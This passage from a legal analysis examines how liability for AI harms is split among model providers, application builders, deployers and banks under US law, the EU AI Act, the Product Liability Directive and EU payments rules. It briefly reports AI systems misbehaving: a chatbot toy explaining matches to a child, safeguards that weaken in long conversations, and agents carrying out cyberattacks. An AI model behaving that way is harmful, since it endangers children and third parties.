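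Workday sells a finished hiring tool, so it is more like an application builder than a model provider, but the spreadsheet comparison could extend to model APIs. If a builder instructs a model to reject everyone without a driving licence, the model is applying the builder's rule. If the builder asks for the ten best candidates, the judgement comes from the model, and an applicant could try to argue that its provider is an agent too. The provider would reply that it agreed only to generate text, not to recruit.

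Even when a court lets someone sue the supplier, the evidence may be hard to get. In 2026 the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. The customers own that data, and Workday's contracts forbid it to access their accounts freely. The court also let Workday withhold its own bias tests of one feature, because Workday's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. An applicant might therefore have to seek data from hundreds of employers to prove what one vendor's software did. This is a good reason to settle in advance which firm must keep and produce the records.

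### Can a supplier foresee what its customers will build?

A supplier of a general tool can object that it cannot foresee every use. The same model may write a bedtime story in one product and summarise contracts in another, and its provider didn't choose the users of either. The model also benefits many people who never pay the provider, so a provider that had to pay for every harm might withhold a product that does more good than harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, the ordinary rule of liability for carelessness, as the main basis for claims against model developers, partly because it takes more account of these wider benefits.

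But it is enough that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not the exact accident. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about firms that deploy AI agents, and notes that published incidents add to what a firm ought to know. The principle applies more generally, and after PIRG's reports a provider can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a chatbot toy telling a child about matches. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may even treat surprising behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

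Unlike a motor maker, a model provider can also often monitor its product after the sale and step in when it sees trouble. Under the Florida negligence law that Conway applied, a defendant has a duty when it creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it. This answers the objection fairly well for common dangers like self-harm and sexual content involving children, but much less well for faults that monitoring cannot reveal, such as the travel agency's out-of-date document.

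A firm that looks for dangers also creates evidence against itself. Google's internal research helped Garcia allege that the company knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that governments also need to regulate in advance.

He also proposes reducing the injured person's burden of proof. If a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. For example, a customer defrauded by a chatbot would not have to find the error in the model's training.

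### Statutes and bills

Legislators have so far done more to limit defences than to divide losses between companies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The model provider and the application builder can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still blame each other. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a similar rule in Connecticut, where since October 2026 employers cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Colorado's law on automated decisions does divide fault between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination.

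The federal AI LEAD Act would put much more of the liability on developers. Senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*. Developers would face claims for defective design and inadequate warnings, and would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that strict liability would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the user.

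Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a deployer (a firm that uses or operates the system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A term capping liability for a child's burns at one year's API fees would be an obvious one to challenge.

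It is unclear how the bill would treat the toymaker. The toymaker operates someone else's model but also designs its own product, so a court might call it a developer. Much could also depend on the provider's terms. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the bill, a substantial modification covers deliberate changes that alter the system's purpose or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A toymaker would therefore be in a weak position if its model's provider banned children's products. This would give providers a reason to ban risky uses in their terms, whether or not they enforced the bans. A court could limit this tactic by finding that a provider had reasonably anticipated a use it knew was common.

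Several proposals in autumn 2026 responded to the risks of AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had argued for it at a hearing the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Without waiting for a new federal law, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

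Congress could also undo some of what the states have done. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A burned child's family could seek compensation under this duty only if the final text allowed private claims, rather than leaving enforcement to the government alone. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

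## European AI and product liability law: duties and liability along the supply chain

The European Union already has laws on the duties of AI firms and on compensation for people their products hurt, both of which Congress is still debating. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets out what firms must do when they build, sell or use AI. A firm that breaks it can be fined, but the money goes to public funds, and the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. That right comes from the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

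### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model provider has duties for its model. An application builder is usually the provider of an AI system, because it turns the model into a finished product and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a firm or public body that uses an AI system in its work.

One firm can have two roles. The travel agency from the first section built its own chatbot and uses it to serve customers, so it is both a system provider and a deployer. A parent who buys a talking bear has no duties, because the Act does not treat people who use AI privately as deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that providers who sell in the EU must comply wherever they are based. A Singapore toymaker and a Californian model provider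 would both have to follow the rules if they sold there.

A builder that rents a model cannot inspect it, so the Act requires the model provider to share information. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 53* lists four main duties. A model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to builders, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model is among the most capable.

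The documents a provider supplies to builders must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, its size, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Safety test results are not on the list. The provider must record its evaluation results in the documentation for regulators, which builders do not receive.

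A toymaker would therefore learn whether the provider allows children's products, but perhaps not how reliably the model still refuses inappropriate requests after half an hour of conversation. The toymaker could argue, it seems correctly, that this is one of the "limitations" it needs to understand. However, the provider is allowed to withhold confidential business information and could try to claim that its test results qualify.

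Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also add a model on its own initiative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties might lead a provider to fix a fault that also affects toys, but a toy bear explaining matches to one child is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

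### When a firm becomes a provider by making changes

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or that serve as safety parts in regulated products. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the rules before selling it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another firm takes over these duties if it does any of the following:

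- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a recruitment firm sets up a general-purpose chat assistant to rank job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, and the assistant's maker did not offer it for that purpose, so the firm becomes the provider of the resulting system. The maker is no longer that system's provider but has to cooperate with the firm. Since an amendment in July 2026, the maker's duties have expressly included disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving the new provider access for testing. A builder would learn more from these disclosures and tests than from the minimum information listed in Annex XII.

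However, the maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Like the AI LEAD Act, this rule gives suppliers a reason to write a ban into their terms even if they do little to enforce it. The recruitment firm would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

A firm that builds a high-risk system on a rented model must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may publish voluntary contract terms for some suppliers.

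The Act is less clear about changes to the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that it does not settle who must comply when one firm fine-tunes another's model. The Commission proposed an answer in guidelines in July 2025. A builder becomes the provider of the modified model if:

**compute used for the modification > one third of the compute used to train the original model**

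Engineers can estimate the compute as roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 25 trillion tokens. A toymaker then fine-tunes it on 50,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through the whole set three times, which makes 150 million tokens. (All these figures are invented.)

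| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Toymaker's fine-tuning | 6 × 200 billion × 150 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

The toymaker has used about one 55,000th of the threshold. To cross it, it would need about 2.8 billion sample conversations.

Builders often don't know how much compute the original training took and cannot estimate it, so the guidelines let them use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. A builder that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind the courts, but it bases its enforcement on them.

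The Commission reasons that a change on this scale probably alters the model in ways its first provider could not foresee. The rule spares nearly all builders a model provider's paperwork, which seems sensible. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small set of badly chosen examples can weaken a model's safeguards. A toymaker that did this by accident would have no duty under Article 53 to document the change, and the provider's documents would still describe the original model. The guidelines also suggest that when a customer fine-tunes a model over an API, it may matter who controls the model's parameters. The provider normally keeps them on its own servers, so it could be responsible for the modified model.

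### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement chiefly to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the Commission had wanted to link the start date to the arrival of standards and guidance, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

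Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe, a law firm, says the delay does not apply to model providers' duties or to the bans already in force.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Position in December 2026 |
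|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Model providers | In force, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable models | In force, with the same extra time for older models |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Mainly builders | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Banned practices | Builders and deployers | In force, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
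| High-risk rules, stand-alone systems | Builders and deployers | Not until 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, systems inside products | Builders and deployers | Not until 2 August 2028 |

The extra time for older models includes GPT-4o, on which Kumma ran, because OpenAI released it in 2024.

Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the start date of the two new bans. The bans cover sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material, and they divide responsibility between builder and deployer. A builder breaks the law if it sells a system that is designed to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such material. A builder that rents an image model therefore needs to check what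 its own product can generate, whatever the model provider has promised.

The postponement affects evidence as well as safety, because providers and deployers will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months once the high-risk rules apply. Toys may still fall outside those rules in 2028, because the omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists the user or adds convenience. That exclusion may well cover a chatbot inside a toy bear.

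Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As far as is publicly known, it had not fined any by early December.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets builders report model providers that break the rules, for instance by supplying poor documentation. Complainants must identify themselves to the Commission, which promises confidentiality. But a small builder may still hesitate to report the provider whose model its product depends on, since the provider might guess who complained.

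Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises model providers, and it supervises applications when the same corporate group makes both the model and the application. If a toymaker uses an unrelated company's model, a national authority will usually supervise the toy while the AI Office supervises the model. The two authorities would have to cooperate to find out which firm caused a dangerous answer.

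### The Product Liability Directive

The revised directive replaces a 1985 law, and both impose strict liability, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The revised directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many of the 27 will meet the deadline. If a state misses it, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

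*Liability for defective products* (2024), adopted by the European Parliament and Council, defines software as a product, even when the customer uses it over a network or pays for it as a service, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. In Florida, Judge Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design.

Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt after following the advice, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A model provider could argue that an AI-powered bear's instructions for lighting a match are also just bad advice. A family suing the provider could reply that the column was a fixed text, while the bear's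 answer came from running software, and that the new directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The family's argument seems better, but courts have not yet decided this.

Several firms may be liable for the same injury. The toymaker is liable for the whole bear, including any defective component, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming its supplier. The model provider is also liable if its model was defective and made the bear defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. In some cases, an online marketplace is liable if it fails to identify a responsible firm in the EU within a month. These rules could matter a great deal to a family in France whose bear came from Singapore and ran on an American model.

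A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by children, and the needs of the product's intended users. A long list of warnings does not make a dangerous product safe. The bear is almost certainly defective under this test if it teaches small children to light matches. The model provider has a better defence, as it would in the United States, because the same instructions are harmless to most adults.

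The provider has its own defences. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the bear's design or from the instructions the toymaker gave the provider. It can usually also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. This defence would be difficult to use for safeguards that weaken in long conversations, since OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that problem. A provider that still controls its software cannot escape liability by proving that the defect appeared only after the sale. If it updates the model behind its API and the refusals get worse, it can be liable.

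When two firms are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. Neither a contract nor a financial ceiling in national law can limit the injured person's claim. The firm that pays can then seek recourse from the other under national law. The directive does not set each firm's share of the loss, and its ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. The caps in model providers' standard terms can therefore still determine who bears the final loss.

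One special rule on recourse protects small software firms. If a company with 12 employees sells speech software to a large appliance maker, the two can agree in advance that the appliance maker will not seek recourse if the software is defective. An injured customer can still bring a claim. Legislators allowed this to encourage small software developers, and because the appliance maker is liable for the whole product anyway. The rule does not help a small toymaker that rents a model from a large provider, because it protects the firm that supplies the component.

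### What the injured person must prove

The family must still prove that the bear was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways.

If the family can show that its claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents from its data and present them in an easily understood form, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

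The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log can count as a failure to meet such a requirement, but only where the law requires a log, and it does not yet require one for most AI applications. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

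The presumption for technically complex cases is the most important one for AI. If the family would find it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, to prove a defect or its role in the injury, it need only show that the point is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to prove otherwise. The family does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. This is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal to let some cases go ahead without direct evidence of the developer's carelessness, but here the issue is the product's safety rather than anyone's conduct.

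The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the defendant and leaves evidence held by other firms to national law. If the family sues only the toymaker, and the model provider holds the logs or the old version of the model, the family may not be able to get them. A careful lawyer would probably sue both firms from the start, even if the toymaker could pay the whole claim.

### Financial losses and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

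The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and, in most cases, damage to property or data used for work. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their losses.

The directive also excludes pure financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. If an AI agent deletes a user's family photographs, she can claim the cost of recovering them, but she cannot claim under the directive if the agent sends €800 of her money to the wrong account. Nor could the traveller who cancelled her booking on a chatbot's bad advice. The directive does not cover privacy violations or discrimination either, so job applicants with a case like Mobley's would need to use other laws.

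The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault rules, including for some losses that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a breach of duty if a firm refused. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a firm's fault caused the AI's output. The injured person would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the harm.

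In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. It formally withdrew it later that year. Opponents had argued that the proposal would add another layer of rules before anyone knew how the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive would work. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, wanted to keep it. He and other supporters feared that without it, injured people would face different rules in each country.

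The objection about extra rules is reasonable for physical injuries, where the two proposals overlapped. It is much weaker for financial losses, which are probably the most common harm from chatbots that give advice and agents that spend money. The traveller can still sue the agency, because she has a contract with it. To recover from the model provider, she would normally have to prove that it was careless, and some countries, including Germany, seldom allow such claims for pure financial loss. The withdrawn proposal would not have changed that, because it left each country to decide which losses count. In countries that allow the claim, it would have made it easier to connect the provider's fault to the chatbot's answer.

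### A toymaker that fine-tunes a rented model

Suppose the toymaker in the compute example uses the model provider's own fine-tuning tool and sells the bear in France in 2027, after France has adopted the new rules. A child is burned as in the earlier example, and the family claims €400,000.

Under the AI Act, the toymaker is the provider of an AI system but not of a model, because it did far too little fine-tuning to count as a model provider. The system is probably not high-risk. The toymaker's main duty is to make clear that the child is talking to an AI, but doing so would not have prevented the burn.

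Under the Product Liability Directive, the toymaker is liable for the bear whether the fault came from the model or from the toymaker's sample conversations. The family's claim against the model provider depends on whether the model was defective. The provider will blame the sample conversations, and the toymaker will reply that the original model already stopped refusing in long conversations.

An expert could test this by running the same half-hour conversation 100 times with each version of the model. If the original gives instructions for lighting a match 4 times and the fine-tuned version does so 60 times, the fine-tuning is the likely cause, whereas counts of 55 and 60 would point to the original model. The provider is probably the only firm that has both versions, and it may have retired one of them by the time of the trial. The directive lets a court order the provider to disclose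 evidence it has, but does not require it to keep old models for possible lawsuits.

The provider's role in the fine-tuning could also count against it. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product when it authorises or consents to a modification. A provider that sells a fine-tuning tool has agreed to the fine-tuning, so it may be unable to argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. It can still argue that the defect came from the toymaker's instructions, and a court could treat the sample conversations as such instructions.

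| What the toymaker does | Is it a model provider under the AI Act? | Whom can the family sue under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes standing instructions for a rented model | No | Toymaker, and the model provider if the model was defective |
| Fine-tunes with the provider's tool | No, if below the threshold | Both, with a dispute over whose contribution caused the defect |
| Downloads a free, non-commercial model and fine-tunes it | No, if below the threshold | Toymaker, but not the model's developer |
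| Retrains a downloaded commercial model with more than a third of the original compute | Yes, for its own changes | Toymaker, and the original developer if the defect was already there |

A family whose toymaker has no money is worst off if the toy uses the free model. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the toymaker alone is liable for the model's defects. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation funds for people who cannot collect from an insolvent firm.

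### Objections from builders and model providers

Builders can complain that they are strictly liable for a component they cannot inspect. The minimum documentation need not include the model's safety tests, and if the model is defective, their contract with the provider may let them recover only a fraction of what they paid the family. This seems the most serious flaw in the scheme. The builder's choice to put the model in a toy justifies strict liability towards the family, but it is a poor reason to leave the builder with losses from a fault that only the provider could have found or fixed.

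They also face uncertainty about when a change makes them responsible. CERRE notes that AI systems change frequently, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The directive's own test of substantial modification is based on changes in purpose and risk, not compute. A builder can therefore stay far below the one-third compute threshold and still count as the manufacturer of a modified product.

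Model providers object that joint and several liability gives claimants reason to sue them whenever a toymaker has little money, even if the toymaker was mostly to blame. Providers do face this risk, but only if the model was defective, and they can reduce it by checking customers' finances before supplying them.

Another concern is that the presumption for complex cases could become the normal rule for AI, although the directive presents it as an exception, because nearly every dispute over a large AI model is technically complex. Providers will probably have to defend more claims with evidence from their own systems. That seems fair where they have the logs and the model version in question, and the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. It is harder on a provider whose model ran on a reseller's servers, because it may have to rebut the presumption without having seen the conversation.

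## European payments law: the bank refunds first and recovers from the third party

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim her whole loss from either firm, but she may wait years for a judgment and gets nothing for purely financial losses. European payments law covers financial losses and works much faster. When money leaves a user's account without her consent, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, even if a third-party provider started the payment and may be at fault. The bank can then claim the money back from that provider.

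These rules come from PSD2, and its successor, the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), keeps them. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the PSR on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2 will probably govern payments until late 2028. The article numbers used here come from the April compromise text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and lawyers may still change them before publication.

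### A €400 payment the user never agreed to

Suppose a user in Ireland pays her gym fee through a third-party provider. One Monday she sees that €400 has left her account through the same provider, for a shop she has never heard of, and she tells her bank. PSD2 and Article 56(4) of the PSR both give the bank until the end of Tuesday to refund her. She does not have to contact the third-party provider or work out what went wrong.

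The bank may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud, and it must report those grounds to the national authority. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and no later than 13 months after it left her account.

If the third-party provider is liable, it must immediately compensate the bank for the €400 and any other loss that the refund caused. The provider also has the burden of proof for its own part of the payment, so the bank does not have to find a fault in the provider's software (Articles 55(1) and 56(5)). Within what PSD2 calls its "sphere of competence", the provider must show that it handled authentication properly, recorded the payment accurately and had no technical fault that affected the payment.

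| What the investigation finds | Who bears the €400 |
|---|---|
| A fault at the third-party provider charged another customer's order to her account | Third-party provider |
| A fault in the bank's app let a stranger approve the payment | Bank |
| A fake website stole her login details, and both firms' systems worked | User up to €50, bank the rest |
| The same theft, but the bank proves that she was grossly negligent | User |
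| She made the payment herself and lied about it | User |

The €50 limit on the customer's liability is in Article 60 of the PSR. The customer pays nothing if she could not have noticed the theft before the payment, or if the bank did not require strong customer authentication. This is a check that combines at least two things, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Gross negligence means more than an ordinary slip. PSD2 gives the example of keeping a security code next to the card, in a form a thief can easily read.

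When a customer loses money through a fake website, and the bank and the third party can both show that their systems worked, the bank bears nearly all of the loss. The party that refunds first therefore also bears the loss when nobody else is liable. This is fairly easy to defend for banks, because they choose how their customers log in and can spread the cost over millions of accounts.

### Why a login record does not prove consent

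Under PSD2, a record of use is not necessarily enough to prove that the user consented to a payment or was grossly negligent. The bank's log may show that someone entered the right password and approved a €400 payment on a registered phone, but a thief who has the user's details and has registered his own phone leaves much the same record. The bank therefore needs supporting evidence. The user probably made the payment if the approval came from the phone she has used for three years and the money went to her landlord, but probably not if someone registered a new phone in another country ten minutes earlier.

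A Polish case shows what would happen if a bank could rely on the login alone. *Payment services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling of 15 October, describes a woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The fraudster used them to transfer about €700 to himself. She told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent with her details.

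The court held that the bank had to refund her immediately anyway. It treated the refund as a separate question from who finally bears the loss. A bank that suspects gross negligence must refund first, and may then seek the money from the customer if it can prove the negligence. If a bank could assert gross negligence and keep the money, the customer would have to sue to get it back.

Users can still lose part of a refund if they report payments late. Chambers' *A payment service user's duty to act without delay on unauthorised payments* covers an earlier ruling by the same court on a user who reported some withdrawals late. The user loses the refund only for payments she reported late deliberately or through gross negligence. If a thief makes five payments and the user, through gross negligence, reports two of them late, she can still recover the other three.

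### How well refunds and recourse work

PSD2 has required immediate refunds since 2018, yet banks have not always paid them. *To nie koniec sporów między płatnikami a bankami* (Holik-Zachwieja, 2026), an opinion piece in a Polish newspaper, argues that Polish banks broke the rule for years and left customers to recover their money themselves. The Bank of Portugal said that the October ruling only confirmed what it already did, according to *BdP diz que acórdão do TJUE sobre fraudes confirma o que já* (Teixeira Alves, 2026). The same directive therefore seems to have protected customers in the two countries quite differently, and the duty to refund did little for Polish customers until a court enforced it.

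There is much less evidence on recourse. No public figures appear to exist on how often European banks claim money back from third-party providers, or how much they get. CGAP's account of recourse in Britain does not show how much the banks recover either.

Recourse probably works better for large faults than for isolated ones. A bank could easily spend more than €400 in staff time reconstructing a single €400 payment and arguing about it with a firm in another country. If the same bug charged 1,000 customers, the bank would have €400,000 at stake and good reason to pursue it. The burden of proof helps the bank in both cases, because it can ask the third-party provider for its evidence instead of investigating everything itself. But a bank that wins the argument will still recover little if the provider has no money, so European law also requires these firms to carry insurance or a comparable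 guarantee.

Banks can fairly complain that they do this work for a service that earns them little. They cannot refuse an authorised third-party provider for commercial reasons and generally cannot charge it for basic access, but they must refund its users first. The best reply is that the user has no practical alternative to asking her bank, because she knows her bank and may not remember the name of the firm that ran the gym's checkout.

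A second complaint is that guaranteed refunds make customers careless. The October ruling leaves banks a remedy, though perhaps a poor one, since few would want to sue a customer over €700. Money.pl's *Przełomowy wyrok TSUE. Banki będą pozywać klientów?* (2026) raises the question of whether they now will. If they do, customers will find out, some perhaps after spending the money, that the refund was provisional, as the Bank of Portugal has pointed out.

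The ruling will also change how banks organise their work, since those used to investigating first would have to refund first. Chambers' *Refund first argue later*, a commentary written before the judgment, predicted that banks would need systems that pay out promptly while the inquiry into gross negligence continues.

### Suppliers, impersonators and advertisers

The PSR extends liability to some technical suppliers, which PSD2 barely mentions. Such a supplier might run the software that checks fingerprints, or the card terminal in a shop, without holding the customer's money. Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt note in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* that the new rules cover certain technical suppliers for the first time.

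Under Article 58, such a supplier is liable if it fails to support strong customer authentication. Its liability must be proportionate, covers only direct financial damage, and cannot exceed the amount of the payment. If a supplier's faulty software lets a thief take €400, the supplier can owe up to €400, but nothing for the rent the customer then missed or the late fee her landlord charged. These limits protect a supplier, which earns perhaps a cent or two per payment, against claims it could not have predicted.

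Article 59 of the PSR covers scams in which a fraudster pretends to be the bank. Under PSD2, a payment the customer was tricked into approving still counts as authorised, so she gets no automatic refund. The PSR requires the bank to refund a consumer in full if the fraudster manipulated her through channels that appeared to belong to the bank, such as its phone number or email address. Observador's report on the committee vote, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026), leads with this refund.

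The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. As The Portugal Brief explains, the bank then has 15 business days to pay or give written reasons for refusing. It may refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence, but it has the burden of proof and must first invite her to explain what happened. It cannot treat her silence alone as evidence against her. The bank gets more time than for an unauthorised payment, and can raise gross negligence before it pays instead of afterwards. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the customer approved the payment.

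The refund does not cover scams in which the fraudster poses as a relative, a courier or a police officer. A bank has some control over how people recognise its calls, but very little over what a stranger writes on WhatsApp. Britain goes further and makes the payer's and the recipient's payment firms share the cost of many such scams. The EU's PSR also requires phone and internet companies to act against faked numbers and addresses.

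Fraudsters often find their victims through advertisements. Article 59b requires very large online platforms and search engines to check that firms advertising financial services have the authorisation they need. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the European Commission will supervise and enforce these platforms' duties. When Parliament and the Council announced their deal in November 2025, they said that a platform would have to compensate banks for refunds if it knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

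The new duties concern specific checks. A technical supplier must support a login check, a platform must check an advertiser's authorisation, and a bank must compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. If the bank gets that comparison wrong, it must refund the payment. It is much easier to decide whether a firm carried out one of these checks than whether it took enough care in general.

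### Access without a contract, and notice of changes

Article 34 of the PSR keeps PSD2's rule that a third-party provider needs no contract with the bank, so the bank cannot use its own terms to shift these losses to the provider. Article 44 adds a list of obstacles that banks may not create, such as demanding an extra registration or checking for themselves whether the user gave the provider permission.

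Under Article 42, a bank can still block a third-party provider over unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank must tell the user why, and the regulator must assess the case once the bank reports it.

Article 43 also requires the bank to give users a dashboard that lists each ongoing permission, the third-party provider that holds it, its purpose and the dates when that provider read the account. Withdrawn and expired permissions stay on the list for two years. In the €400 case, the dashboard would show that the gym's third-party provider held a permission for recurring payments. This would give the user some evidence beyond her own word, though it would not prove who caused the extra charge.

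A third-party provider depends on an interface that the bank can change. If the bank renames a field or changes the order of its login steps, the provider's software may stop working or misread a response. The bank must publish the interface's specifications and provide a test facility where third-party providers can try their software without touching real accounts. Current rules require the bank to give them at least three months' notice of a technical change, except in an emergency. Article 35 of the PSR sets the notice period at two months.

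The notice covers changes to the interface, but not every change behind it. A bank can tighten its fraud filters overnight, and the third-party provider may notice only that more payments fail. This matters little when a filter only approves or rejects payments, but it would matter much more if the system behind the interface generated the responses itself, as an AI model does.

### Who should refund the user of an AI application?

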